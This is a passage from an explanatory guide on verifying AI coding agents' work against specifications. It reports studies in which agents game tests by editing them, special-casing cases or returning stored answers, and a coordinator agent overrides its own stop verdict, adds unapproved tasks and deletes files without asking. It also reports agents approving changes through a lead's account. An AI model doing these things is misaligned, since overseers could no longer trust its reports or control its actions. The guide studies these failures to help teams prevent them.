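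Many of the failed tests had weak assertions. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. It used messages that the function had already processed, and checked that the function returned 0, took no action and left both messages in the mailbox. A function that does nothing would pass all of these checks. The engineers' solution used cases with a visible effect, such as a rule that deletes messages and reduces the mailbox from three messages to one.

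The export's test for an empty range has the same weakness, because an export that never returned any orders would pass it. The export also needs a test for a range that contains orders.

Agents usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The requirements and invariants for the export cover both, so the developers can ask for these tests by number:

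| What to check | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can download a stranger's orders | Sign in as customer 4127, request the export for customer 4128 and confirm that the file contains none of 4128's orders. | R8 |
| The response does not reveal who is a customer | Without signing in, request an export for a real customer number and an invented one, and compare the responses. | R9 |
| The export leaves stored orders alone | Copy the order tables, run an export and compare the tables with the copy. | I3 |
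| The mobile app still gets positive refunds | Fetch a refunded order through the orders interface before and after the agent's change, and compare the amounts. | I1 |

Naming the missing tests is more effective than asking for more tests. The stronger models in *SWE Atlas* wrote fewer tests than the weaker ones but chose them more precisely.

### Why code and tests can share a mistake

Suppose an agent takes "1 to 31 March" to mean up to the start of 31 March. It writes an export that leaves out orders from the last day, then a boundary test that expects an order from 30 March to be in the file and one from 31 March to be missing. The test passes because it and the export share the same misreading, so passing shows only that the agent was consistent.

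*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured how often this might happen. When one agent wrote both a fix and a test for each bug, the fix was wrong in 38.3% of cases and the test in 27.7%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.383 × 0.277 ≈ 10.6%

of cases. The actual figure was 19.9%, or 1.87 times as high. The study attributes this to a shared misinterpretation of the intended behaviour. Difficult bugs could produce some of the same pattern, since they make both tasks harder even without a shared misreading.

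Writing the test first helps a little, because the agent then has no code of its own to copy the mistake from. One system that does this, and then strengthens the test against deliberately faulty versions of the fix, raised the share of bugs fixed by 8 percentage points, to 69.4%. Having a different agent write the test from the specification, without seeing the code, should also reduce copying. However, two agents that use the same model may still misread a sentence in the same way.

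The surest remedy is to get the expected result from a person. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, makes this quick. It finds inputs on which several generated programs disagree and shows the user the possible results as tests to approve or reject. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user answers no, the result should not repeat an element, and TiCoder discards the programs that do. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The programs were short benchmark exercises, so the gain might be smaller on a real project.

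The approved tests remain useful as regression tests. They can also show people the consequences of a rule they have already agreed to. The support staff approved UTC for the export, but they may not have considered a customer in New York who places an order at 20:30 on 31 March, when it is 00:30 on 1 April in UTC. The developers can ask them whether that order belongs in the March file. If the staff say no, they confirm the rule and give the developers an expected result that no agent wrote. If they say yes, the shop has to reconsider R4 before the agent builds anything on it.

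## Checking that passing tests mean the requirement is met

Suppose the agent finishes the orders export and every test passes. The boundary test uses four orders around the start and end of March, and the file contains the right two. Another test exports March for a customer who placed 250 orders that month, and the file contains all 250. Then a customer who placed 120 orders in March downloads a file with only 20.

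The agent's code fetches a customer's orders in pages of 100, newest first. It removes the orders outside the requested dates from each page and stops when fewer than 100 are left, as if that page were the last. This customer placed 80 orders in April, 120 in March and 50 in February:

| Customer's orders | Orders on the first page | Left after the date filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, around the ends of March | 4 | 2 | Stops with both orders |
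| 250, all in March | 100 | 100 | Goes on to the next pages and finds all 250 |
| 250, from February to April | 100 | 20 | Stops with 20 of the 120 March orders |

The date filter and the paging each work alone but fail when used together. The program passes the tests even though it violates R1, which requires exactly one row for each order in the range.

Tests can also reject a program that the specification allows. The shop's tests call a function named `export`, which none of the requirements mentions. An agent that named its function `build_order_file` would fail them all, even if every file the function produced was correct.

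In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built an AI judge to screen coding tasks for both kinds of error. Its best scores were 95% for judging whether a task description was clear but only 81% for judging whether the tests matched it, on a scale that combines false alarms and misses.

### When wrong programs pass

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) measured how far passing tests can overstate what an agent has built. (Another 2026 benchmark has the same name.) Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests, which the agent never saw, combined those features without adding any requirements. For example, the visible tests for the database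 task check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test needs both in one query.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

If the orders export passed all 12 visible tests and 6 of the 8 held-out tests, the gap between the two pass rates would be 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised the search for better versions. In the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among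 tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues call this number the "reward hacking gap" and treat anything above zero as a sign that the agent gamed the tests, but ordinary mistakes can also raise it above zero. The agent in the orders export made a mistake about when to stop, and it would have the same gap as an agent that had deliberately written code only for the visible tests.

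Several of the paper's results suggest that honest failure is the more common cause. When the researchers inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the parts could not share information, which the researchers say is not deliberate. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is hard.

The clearest case is a C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision. It was developed against a different set of tests, so nobody could have gamed SpecBench's visible tests, yet it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which its development tests did not cover. A gap of zero does not mean success either, since some compilers that did not work at all also had a gap of zero.

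Some agents gamed the tests. One "compiler" returned stored answers instead of compiling, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An automatic search for the highest score on the visible tests chose it over an earlier, genuine compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A team needs to reject a program that fails the held-out tests whether the agent made an honest mistake or gamed the visible ones, but the cause affects what to do next. A mistake needs a fix and a better test, while gaming casts doubt on the rest of the agent's work.

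Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. Adding combination tests to the visible set reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

Tests sometimes miss the main point of a request. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 random tasks from that benchmark and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task asked for forum software that lets people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

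Stricter tests catch more wrong programs, but they can also reject correct ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing changes from the 30 best agents. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 rejected changes to Django and judged eight to be correct. In seven of those, the stronger test required a detail of the official fix that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message.

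### When right programs fail

To prevent this problem, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface listing the relevant functions and their parameters. People consulted the tests when writing the requirements. In one task, an agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements call for a function named `stage_from_google_books`, a name that nobody could infer from the problem statement.

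To see how much this information mattered, Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces and ran two models again:

| Model | Tasks solved with everything | Tasks solved with the problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

They attribute the drop to tests that required particular names, signatures (the parameters a function takes) or behaviour, and so rejected valid alternatives. That explains only part of the drop, because the deleted text also contained real decisions. In the Open Library task, for example, the program should turn to Google Books only if the request has two particular settings. An agent that left out this condition would have built the wrong thing. The two pass rates don't show how many of the failed programs were correct.

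Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, came closer to an answer by loosening the tests and regrading old solutions. They first had two models from different companies read each task's description and tests, then judge whether the tests would accept every correct fix written by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The models judged the tests too strict in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On tasks with known answers, they caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

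In one flagged task, a date selector in Django crashed when someone entered a huge number. The issue's only stated requirement was that it stop crashing, but the test passed only if it returned the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, would fail.

A model then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 solutions that had failed now passed. Some of these are probably still wrong, since a weaker test lets more programs through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed. The results still suggest that many failures on the flagged tasks came from the tests.

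Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, counting each under its main fault:

| Fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the result | 247 | Right programs fail |
| The tests require something the description never states | 141 | Right programs fail |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Wrong programs pass |
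| The description gives away part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| The description contradicts the tests | 15 | Right programs fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. According to the description, the program should use the folder's name if it couldn't read the application's name. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent solved the task before the repair, which added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All the systems tested solved it afterward. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks.

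The audits differ on how common weak tests are. Weak tests were the main fault in fewer than 5% of the tasks Dan and colleagues examined, but they were the fault OpenAI's engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark. The LessWrong audit found them to be the most frequent problem. One reason for the difference may be that an overly strict test produces a failure, which somebody investigates, while a weak test produces a pass. One of the two main audits by Dan and colleagues started from failed runs, so it could not have found weak tests.

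Their rule for repairs also works for an ordinary ticket. The description must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. They never loosened a test to fit a description, but the shop's developers can change either because they own both. They can add the function name `export` to the specification. A better option is to state the web address that customers use in the specification and have the tests request the file through it.

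### When the description and the tests contradict each other

Suppose an old test for a discarded draft of the export expects a $40 refund to appear as 40, while R7 requires −40. No program can satisfy both without treating the test as a special case. The agent should report the conflict, but it might instead do whatever makes the test pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing tasks to conflict with their descriptions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. It told agents to follow the description, so they could pass the tests only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had changed, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. Agents edited the tests or wrote code that treated the tested cases differently. Newer models still do this, and *SpecGuard* (Biyani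 and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench.

In some of these passes, the agent may have followed the test without breaking any stated requirement. In Biyani and Dvijotham's own set of altered tasks, built in the same style, 51 of 349 changed tests concerned behaviour that the description never specified.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. These are the results for GPT-5 on tasks with two contradictory tests:

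| Remedy | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and explain flawed tests (short problems) | 92% | 1% |
| The same instruction (SWE-bench) | 66% | 54% |
| Also let the agent end the task by calling for a person (SWE-bench) | 54% | 9% |

The option to call for a person helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. That model mostly edited the tests, so making them read-only worked better. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for all the models tried, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback.

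SpecGuard looks for contradictions before the agent starts. One AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether they are incompatible:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

No program f satisfies both the specification and the test. For the export, the specification requires f(refund of 40) = −40 and the test requires f(refund of 40) = 40, but f can't return two values for one input. Lean's proof that no such program exists is a *conflict certificate* that anyone can recheck.

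With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system produced certificates for 51.1% of the altered SWE-bench tasks. The comparison below is with the same model acting as a judge, using a majority of five verdicts:

| Outcome | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

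The judge's 60.2% is calculated by subtraction. Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that the judge missed nearly five times as many conflicts as SpecGuard, but the judge also found slightly more. SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually returned "inconclusive" where the judge wrongly cleared the task. A team that treated every inconclusive result as a warning would catch about 92% of the conflicts but would also hold up roughly 24% of sound tasks.

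A certificate is only as reliable as the translations behind it. In an audit of 60 certified cases, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. The system found nine of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in GitHub projects, eight of them with certificates. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. For a feature as small as the export, a developer could find the refund conflict in minutes by reading each test beside its requirement.

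### Whether maintainers would merge the result

Even a fair test leaves out much of what a project's maintainers care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

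METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used that 68% as its baseline. For example, if maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Changes were rejected for poor style as well as for damaging other code or failing to solve the problem, so the rejections don't mean that half of the changes were wrong. Style accounted for a larger share of the rejections for some of the newer models. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

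METR found little sign of overly strict tests. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed change for only one issue. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu, who loosened the tests and found that 61% of failed solutions then passed. However, METR's sample was tiny and included tasks with fair tests, and the maintainers could also reject a working change for its style.

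A merge doesn't prove that a change is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents claimed made software faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower, and nearly half changed its behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. Many projects may not review such changes closely. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

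### A procedure for the orders export

The shop's developers can guard against both kinds of error in five steps.

1. **Trace each requirement to a check.** They list R1 to R12 and I1 to I5 beside the tests. A requirement without a test may hide a fault, and a test without a requirement may reject a good program. For instance, a test that expects dates in the form 2026-03-31 has no requirement behind it, because R2 names the date column but not its format. They should add the format to R2 or accept any clear date. Some programs in the BaxBench study failed for the same reason.

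2. **Hold some tests out.** The agent needs most of the tests for feedback, so the developers hold back only a few and store them outside the repository. If one fails, they tell the agent which requirement the export breaks, without showing it the test. Once the agent has seen a held-out test, it becomes an ordinary visible test and the developers write a replacement.

3. **Test combinations.** Dates, paging, refunds, customer identity, text escaping and invalid ranges make six features and 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Pairs that act on the same rows or the same request come first. None of the tests below adds a requirement:

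| Requirements | Visible test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R4 | Four orders around the ends of March | 250 orders from February to April, exporting only March |
| R5 and R6 | A range of 367 days; a valid range without orders | A range of 367 days for a customer with no orders, who should get the message and no file |
| R7 and R12 | One refund of $40 | A refund that appears only on the third page |
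| R8 | A request that contains another customer's number | The same request when both customers have several pages of orders |

4. **Protect the test files.** The agent gets read-only access to the tests and an explicit way to report a faulty one. For the final check, the developers apply its change to a fresh copy of the repository, restore the original tests and run everything there. Dan and colleagues adopted a similar procedure after some agents forged missing software packages outside their submitted changes. Their programs passed on the agent's own machine but failed on a clean one.

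5. **Read the change.** The reader looks for special cases that no requirement explains and for places where one feature depends on another. In the export, the question is what happens when the date filter removes most of a page. An AI reviewer can help, but it should not be the only one. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review changes that passed the benchmark's tests but were wrong, and every model accepted at least 45% of them at every effort setting. Some of those verdicts were defensible, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the issue might not have required what the stronger test checked.

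The first held-out test fails because the export has 20 rows instead of 120. The developers tell the agent that the export breaks R1 for customers with many orders. The agent changes the code to stop only when a page has fewer than 100 orders before the date filter is applied, and the test now passes. A special case for customers with exactly 250 orders would have passed it too, so the developers also run a new held-out test with 430 orders spread over a year and read the few lines that changed.

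## Reviewing and enforcing a specification during the work

So far, the shop's developers have moved the orders export through each step by hand. Several tools turn the same steps into a workflow where the agent writes a file at each stage and a person can approve it before the next stage begins. These files help only if someone finds the mistakes in them before the agent starts coding and the agent then follows the files.

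### From request to validation in three tools

GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec are open-source toolkits that add commands or skills (packaged instructions) to an existing coding agent. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has its own agent. The table draws on GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, on Kiro's documentation as updated between June and November 2026, and on the OpenSpec notes, up to version 2.3.0 (2 December), in Releasebot's *Fission AI Release Notes* (2026). GitHub's guide is undated, but *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) lists Spec Kit's 28 October release as version 1.2.5. The details of Spec Kit's specification template come from Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, a profile dated 18 July.

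| Stage | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer sets the project's principles once, then describes each feature. | The developer describes a feature or a bug. | The developer asks the agent to propose a change. |
| Specification | `spec.md`, with user stories, scenarios, edge cases and numbered requirements | `requirements.md`, with user stories and acceptance criteria in EARS form | A "delta" that lists the requirements to add or modify |
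| Plan | Design files that cover the technology and architecture | `design.md`, with the architecture, data, error handling and testing strategy | A plan for the change |
| Task list | `tasks.md`, in order of dependency | `tasks.md`, with dependencies and optional tasks | `tasks.md` |
| Implementation | The agent does all the tasks or one phase at a time. | The agent does one task at a time, or runs independent tasks in parallel. | The agent applies the plan. |
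| Validation | The `converge` command compares the code with the files and adds tasks for any gaps. | The agent runs the tests planned in the design. | The agent verifies the change and archives it, which updates the main specification. |

The tools pause for approval at different points. In Kiro's Requirements-First Workflow, the developer confirms the requirements before Kiro generates the design, and reviews the design before Kiro generates the task list. Kiro's Quick Spec mode generates all three files without stopping. In Spec Kit's full workflow, the developer answers questions about unclear points and ticks off a checklist on the quality of the requirements. If any box is still empty, the `implement` command stops for confirmation before proceeding. OpenSpec's agent reports that the plan is ready for review, and the developer then asks it to apply the plan.

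Kiro's bug-fix format also covers behaviour that must stay the same, written as what the system "shall continue to" do. That wording would suit the invariants for the orders export.

### When a requirement changes midway

Suppose the agent has begun coding when the support staff notice a gap in the specification. A customer places an order on 30 March and the shop refunds it on 2 April. R4 assigns an order to the day the customer placed it but has no rule for dating refunds, so the refund could belong in either month's file. The staff choose April, and the developers add a sentence to R4: "A refund counts on the date the shop issued it."

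When a requirement changes during the work, a developer using Kiro edits `requirements.md` and clicks Refine in `design.md`, which updates the design and the tasks. Kiro's *Best practices*, updated on 25 September 2026, also describes a Sync Files button that creates tasks for new requirements. GitHub's guide has no command for handling such a change. The closest alternative is to edit `spec.md`, regenerate the plan and tasks, and run `analyze`, which reports conflicts between the three files but doesn't change them. After the agent has revised the code, `converge` checks for anything the agent missed.

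OpenSpec keeps proposed requirements separate from agreed ones. The developer changes R4 in the delta, and the main specification stays the same until the agent archives the change. If the export change has already been archived, the team opens a new change that lists R4 as modified.

If the developer makes a correction only in the code or only in the chat, the outdated sentence stays in the specification, where the agent can read it in the next session. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Unless told otherwise, the agents followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. The developer should also check that any finished task based on the old R4 has been reopened.

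### Reviewing the specification before any code exists

Two developers could have found the refund gap earlier by working through an example. Each would have used R1 to R12 to write out, by hand, the March and April files for a customer with one order and one later refund. Any difference between their files would have revealed a gap in the specification. This exercise takes a few minutes and tests how people who have to act on the specification interpret it.

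People also have to check whether a specification matches the user's intent. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, which explains the product's automated review, says that only the user knows whether it does. Software can still check general qualities, such as whether two requirements contradict each other.

Kiro first uses a language model to rewrite vague requirements as testable ones. A solver then compares several logical translations of each requirement, as in the method of Hall and Eiers. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro accepts the majority version. If a few versions dominate, it asks the developer to choose. If the translations differ widely, it discards them, and the requirement needs new wording. The solver also searches for contradictions and for situations that no requirement covers.

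In Kiro's own example, one criterion required a property website to "remove" a deleted record and another required it to keep the record for audits. The review resolved the conflict and added three criteria, including one that blocks deletion while a property has active leases. That rule is sensible, but it is a business decision that nobody had made, so a person has to review the additions as well as the original text. Kiro's makers also acknowledge that the solver can flag problems that could arise only in impossible situations, because specifications leave out facts that everyone in a field knows.

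A team can also ask a second model to look for defects. It should start in a fresh session with only the documents, since the first model's explanations may carry over its assumptions. The evidence for this is modest. In an experiment by Song that Abdo and Brom summarise, a review in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the original session. It didn't do significantly better than a single review in the original session, or than a review by a separate reviewer that knew the context.

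A fixed list of defects makes either kind of review less dependent on what the reviewer happens to notice. An experiment from 1995, also cited by Abdo and Brom, found that readers of requirements caught more faults when they looked for particular classes of defect than when they used a general checklist or none. Abdo and Brom gave their own reviewing model a separate list for each stage of the work. These are the defects it cited most often in its 75 "blocking" findings, which the agent had to fix before handing over the document:

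| Defect | Times cited | How it might look in the orders export |
|---|---|---|
| Technical claim without proof | 15 | "The shared search function includes the last day", with no pointer to the code |
| Subjective acceptance criterion | 11 | "The file is easy to read." |
| Check that nobody can run as written | 9 | A command that calls a test file that doesn't exist |
| Earlier decision left out | 8 | No mention of the 366-day limit |
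| Two decisions in one record | 7 | One entry that settles both the file format and the time zone |
| Specification that decides for itself | 6 | "Refunds count on the date of the original order", when nobody has chosen that |

### How well models find defects in specifications

*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on design proposals from five open-source projects (Kubernetes, React, Rust, TVM and vLLM). Each agent receives a proposal as its author first submitted it, the project's code at that date and the discussions of earlier proposals. The agent has to list what is missing, ambiguous, inconsistent or wrong in the proposal, without writing any code. A separate benchmark from Weco AI, also called SpecBench, compares a finished program's results on visible and held-out tests.

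The answer key consists of the defects that contributors raised when they discussed the proposal. An agent may list 25% more defects than the key contains, so a key of 10 allows 13 attempts. A panel of language models sorted the defects into core ones and others, and core defects count double:

score = (2 × core defects found + other defects found) / (2 × core defects + other defects)

If six of the 10 defects are core, an agent that finds four core defects and one other scores (8 + 1) / (12 + 4) = 56%.

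The best agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, averaged 44.4%. That figure probably understates how useful its reviews would be, because an agent gets no credit for a real defect that the contributors missed. It also doesn't show how many of the agent's other findings were false alarms. Models judged whether each finding matched the key, and no people took the test for comparison. The proposals concern large systems whose maintainers draw on years of history in their arguments, so a model should do better on twelve requirements for a CSV file. Newer models may do better on both. Even so, a model's failure to find defects is weak evidence that a specification has none.

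### Limits the agent follows and limits the software enforces

A good specification still has to survive the implementation. Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, distinguishes three ways to hold an agent to the rules:

- **Persuasion** relies on instructions, which the model can ignore.
- **Front-loaded structure** puts the effort into the specification and the plan, then trusts the agent to build what they describe.
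- **Controls the agent cannot edit** are programs that decide when work may continue.

Hartman uses Spec Kit as the example of front-loaded structure, because tests are optional during the build and no program checks the code against the project's principles. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes Spec Kit's commands as shortcuts to complex prompts, so detecting an empty checkbox and raising a question about it depends on the model.

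One tool can contain both instructions and enforced limits. OpenSpec 2.3.0 lets a team add its own actions at set points, such as checking for overlapping changes before creating a new one. Its release notes describe these actions as agent instructions, not enforced checks. The archive command, however, is ordinary software, and since version 1.16.1 it has rejected a change that puts a requirement under an unrecognised heading. Earlier versions gave a warning and dropped the requirement.

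Consort, Hartman's own framework, puts most of the control in software. A program chooses the next step, waits for a person's approval and prevents the agent from changing the tests during a unit of work. It counts the work as finished only when the tests pass against a copy of a real database. Hartman, who works at Databricks, has not yet shown that this produces better code and presents the claim as a hypothesis to test in a planned experiment.

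*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about whether agents keep to their limits. In 14 runs from the same starting point, agents translated parts of a physics program from Fortran to C++. Eleven runs used a loop in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. In eight of these, a program called CodeScribe counted the steps and rejected forbidden commands, and no agent exceeded its limits. In the other three of the eleven, Claude Code received the limits only in its prompt. Its agents frequently exceeded them, and one took 67 steps against a limit of 30.

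With Claude Opus 5, the enforced loop cost $0.95 to $1.07 per translated file and the prompted loop $1.18 and $1.88. Enforcement may not explain the whole difference, because CodeScribe, which the same research group develops, also manages the model's context and caching. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, made 130 and 148 tool calls per file under CodeScribe, compared with 40 in Claude Code, partly because CodeScribe enforced strict limits and kept rejecting its commands. Sonnet 5 finished three files in every run.

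Enforcing a test doesn't help where the specification leaves something out. Dhruv and colleagues had not specified how to translate Fortran's definitions of number types. Some runs produced actual C++ types and others produced plain integers, and both versions passed every test because no other code used the definitions.

For the orders export, the developers can turn several instructions into enforced limits:

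| Limit | Instruction | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits only permitted files. | The scope statement | A script compares the contents of every file with a saved copy and rejects any other change. |
| The agent leaves stored orders alone. | "Must not change" | The agent's database account can read the order tables but not write to them. |
| Coding starts only after approval. | "Wait for approval." | The agent cannot start until a person has recorded the approval in a file that it can't edit. |
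| A session ends after 30 steps. | "Stop after 30 steps." | The program that runs the agent counts the steps and ends the session. |

A program can't enforce every instruction. It can block an edit to the shared search function, but it can't determine whether the agent should have asked about refund dates.

An enforced approval also fails if the agent can give it. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a financial start-up that required a second person to approve each change. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account. The person who approves the export therefore needs an account that the agent can't use.

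### A gated workflow in practice

Abdo and Brom's main study examined a workflow that relied almost entirely on instructions. They reviewed the records of nine features in seven projects, all run in Claude Code between 11 September and the end of October 2026. Four features were software, including a Fortran solver and a test of a trading strategy. The other five delivered books, a research dossier or the paper itself.

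Work passed through six stages: a record of decisions, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user had to approve each document before the next stage began. A reviewing agent with read-only tools checked each document against a list of defects for that stage. During execution, a coordinating agent gave each task to a fresh agent, along with a list of the files it could change. After every block of tasks, the coordinator compared the size and modification time of each file with an earlier inventory. If it found a change not declared in any task, it was supposed to stop.

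Five of the nine features had every planned task completed, and across all nine, 288 of 581 tasks were completed. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the first review found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Nobody checked whether these were real defects. The reviewer was told that "no defect found" was the usual answer but gave it in only five of 111 reports, so it may have been too strict.

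Further reviews used a lot of computing and found less. In the three projects with transcripts, the coordinator ordered 51 repeat reviews that the workflow didn't call for. Thirty of them followed a report that listed no blocking defects, and six of those found new ones. Because the coordinator had revised the documents between reviews, the new defects may have come from the revisions.

The coordinator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks:

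| Source of the change | Checks | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| The coordinator, acting on the authors' requests | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| An agent that ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

The rule stopped work in only four cases, three of them because of file synchronisation that looked harmless. In three others, the coordinator noted a reason and carried on. On one occasion it recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. Two further rounds stopped because a task failed its own check, and another paused after the coordinator deleted the synchronised files without asking.

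The 11 cases are not a reliable count of undeclared changes, because the coordinator judged its own checks. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that it had recorded as clean. The coordinator also once misread a reply as permission to replace the figures in a chapter, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them, but the coordinator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later had the replacement undone.

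The agents that carried out the tasks did better and left one undeclared change in the project folders, but they broke other rules, for example by deleting temporary folders without confirmation. The study can't show that the file lists caused this, because it had no control group. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs it had written itself. The failures they report are more convincing than the successes, since people have little reason to invent faults in their own design. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks and the stop rule into software, which they have not tested, and adding a way to approve requests made during the work.

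### Böckeler's objections and the tool makers' replies

Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and doubted that one workflow could suit tasks of every size. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit needed so many steps for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler thought ordinary AI-assisted coding would have finished it in the same time.

Tool makers have largely accepted that some tasks don't need a full specification process. In *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, an announcement that SiliconANGLE (2026) dates to 12 May, Sharma concedes that Kiro's approvals "can feel like more process than the problem requires". Kiro now recommends a quick fix in chat for typos and well-understood one-line changes, Quick Spec for familiar features, and the full workflow for unfamiliar or regulated work. GitHub's guide offers five commands for smaller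 features and nine for production features, and GitHub lists 18 presets that adjust the process. The developer still has to judge the size of the task first. In *From Prompt to Process*, Macedo (2026) scored six toolkits on specification, context, roles, execution, validation and portability, and found that none was strong on all six criteria. Macedo was the only rater and created one of the toolkits.

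The replies to Böckeler's second objection, that there is too much text to review, are weaker. Spec Kit's files repeated each other and the existing code, and Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Quick Spec removes the approvals, so the developer can skip the reading, but it still generates the same three files. Kiro's automated review turns some of the reading into questions with two possible answers, but it can also make the document longer, as when the five criteria for deleting a property became eight.

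Böckeler's remaining objection is that agents don't reliably follow the documents. Besides the agent that duplicated existing classes, Böckeler saw one apply a project principle far too eagerly. Spec Kit's `converge` command now checks the code against the specification after the build. This is useful, but a model does the checking and may overlook the same sentence that the coding model missed. Tests and enforced limits are better where a program can determine whether the agent complied.

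For everything else, Böckeler trusts small steps more than long documents, and both tools let developers work that way. The shop's developers could first have the agent build only the part of the export that selects the right customer's orders, which covers R1, R4 and R8. They would run the tests for those three and read the change before the agent starts on refunds and text escaping.

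## How teams use specifications and what studies find they gain

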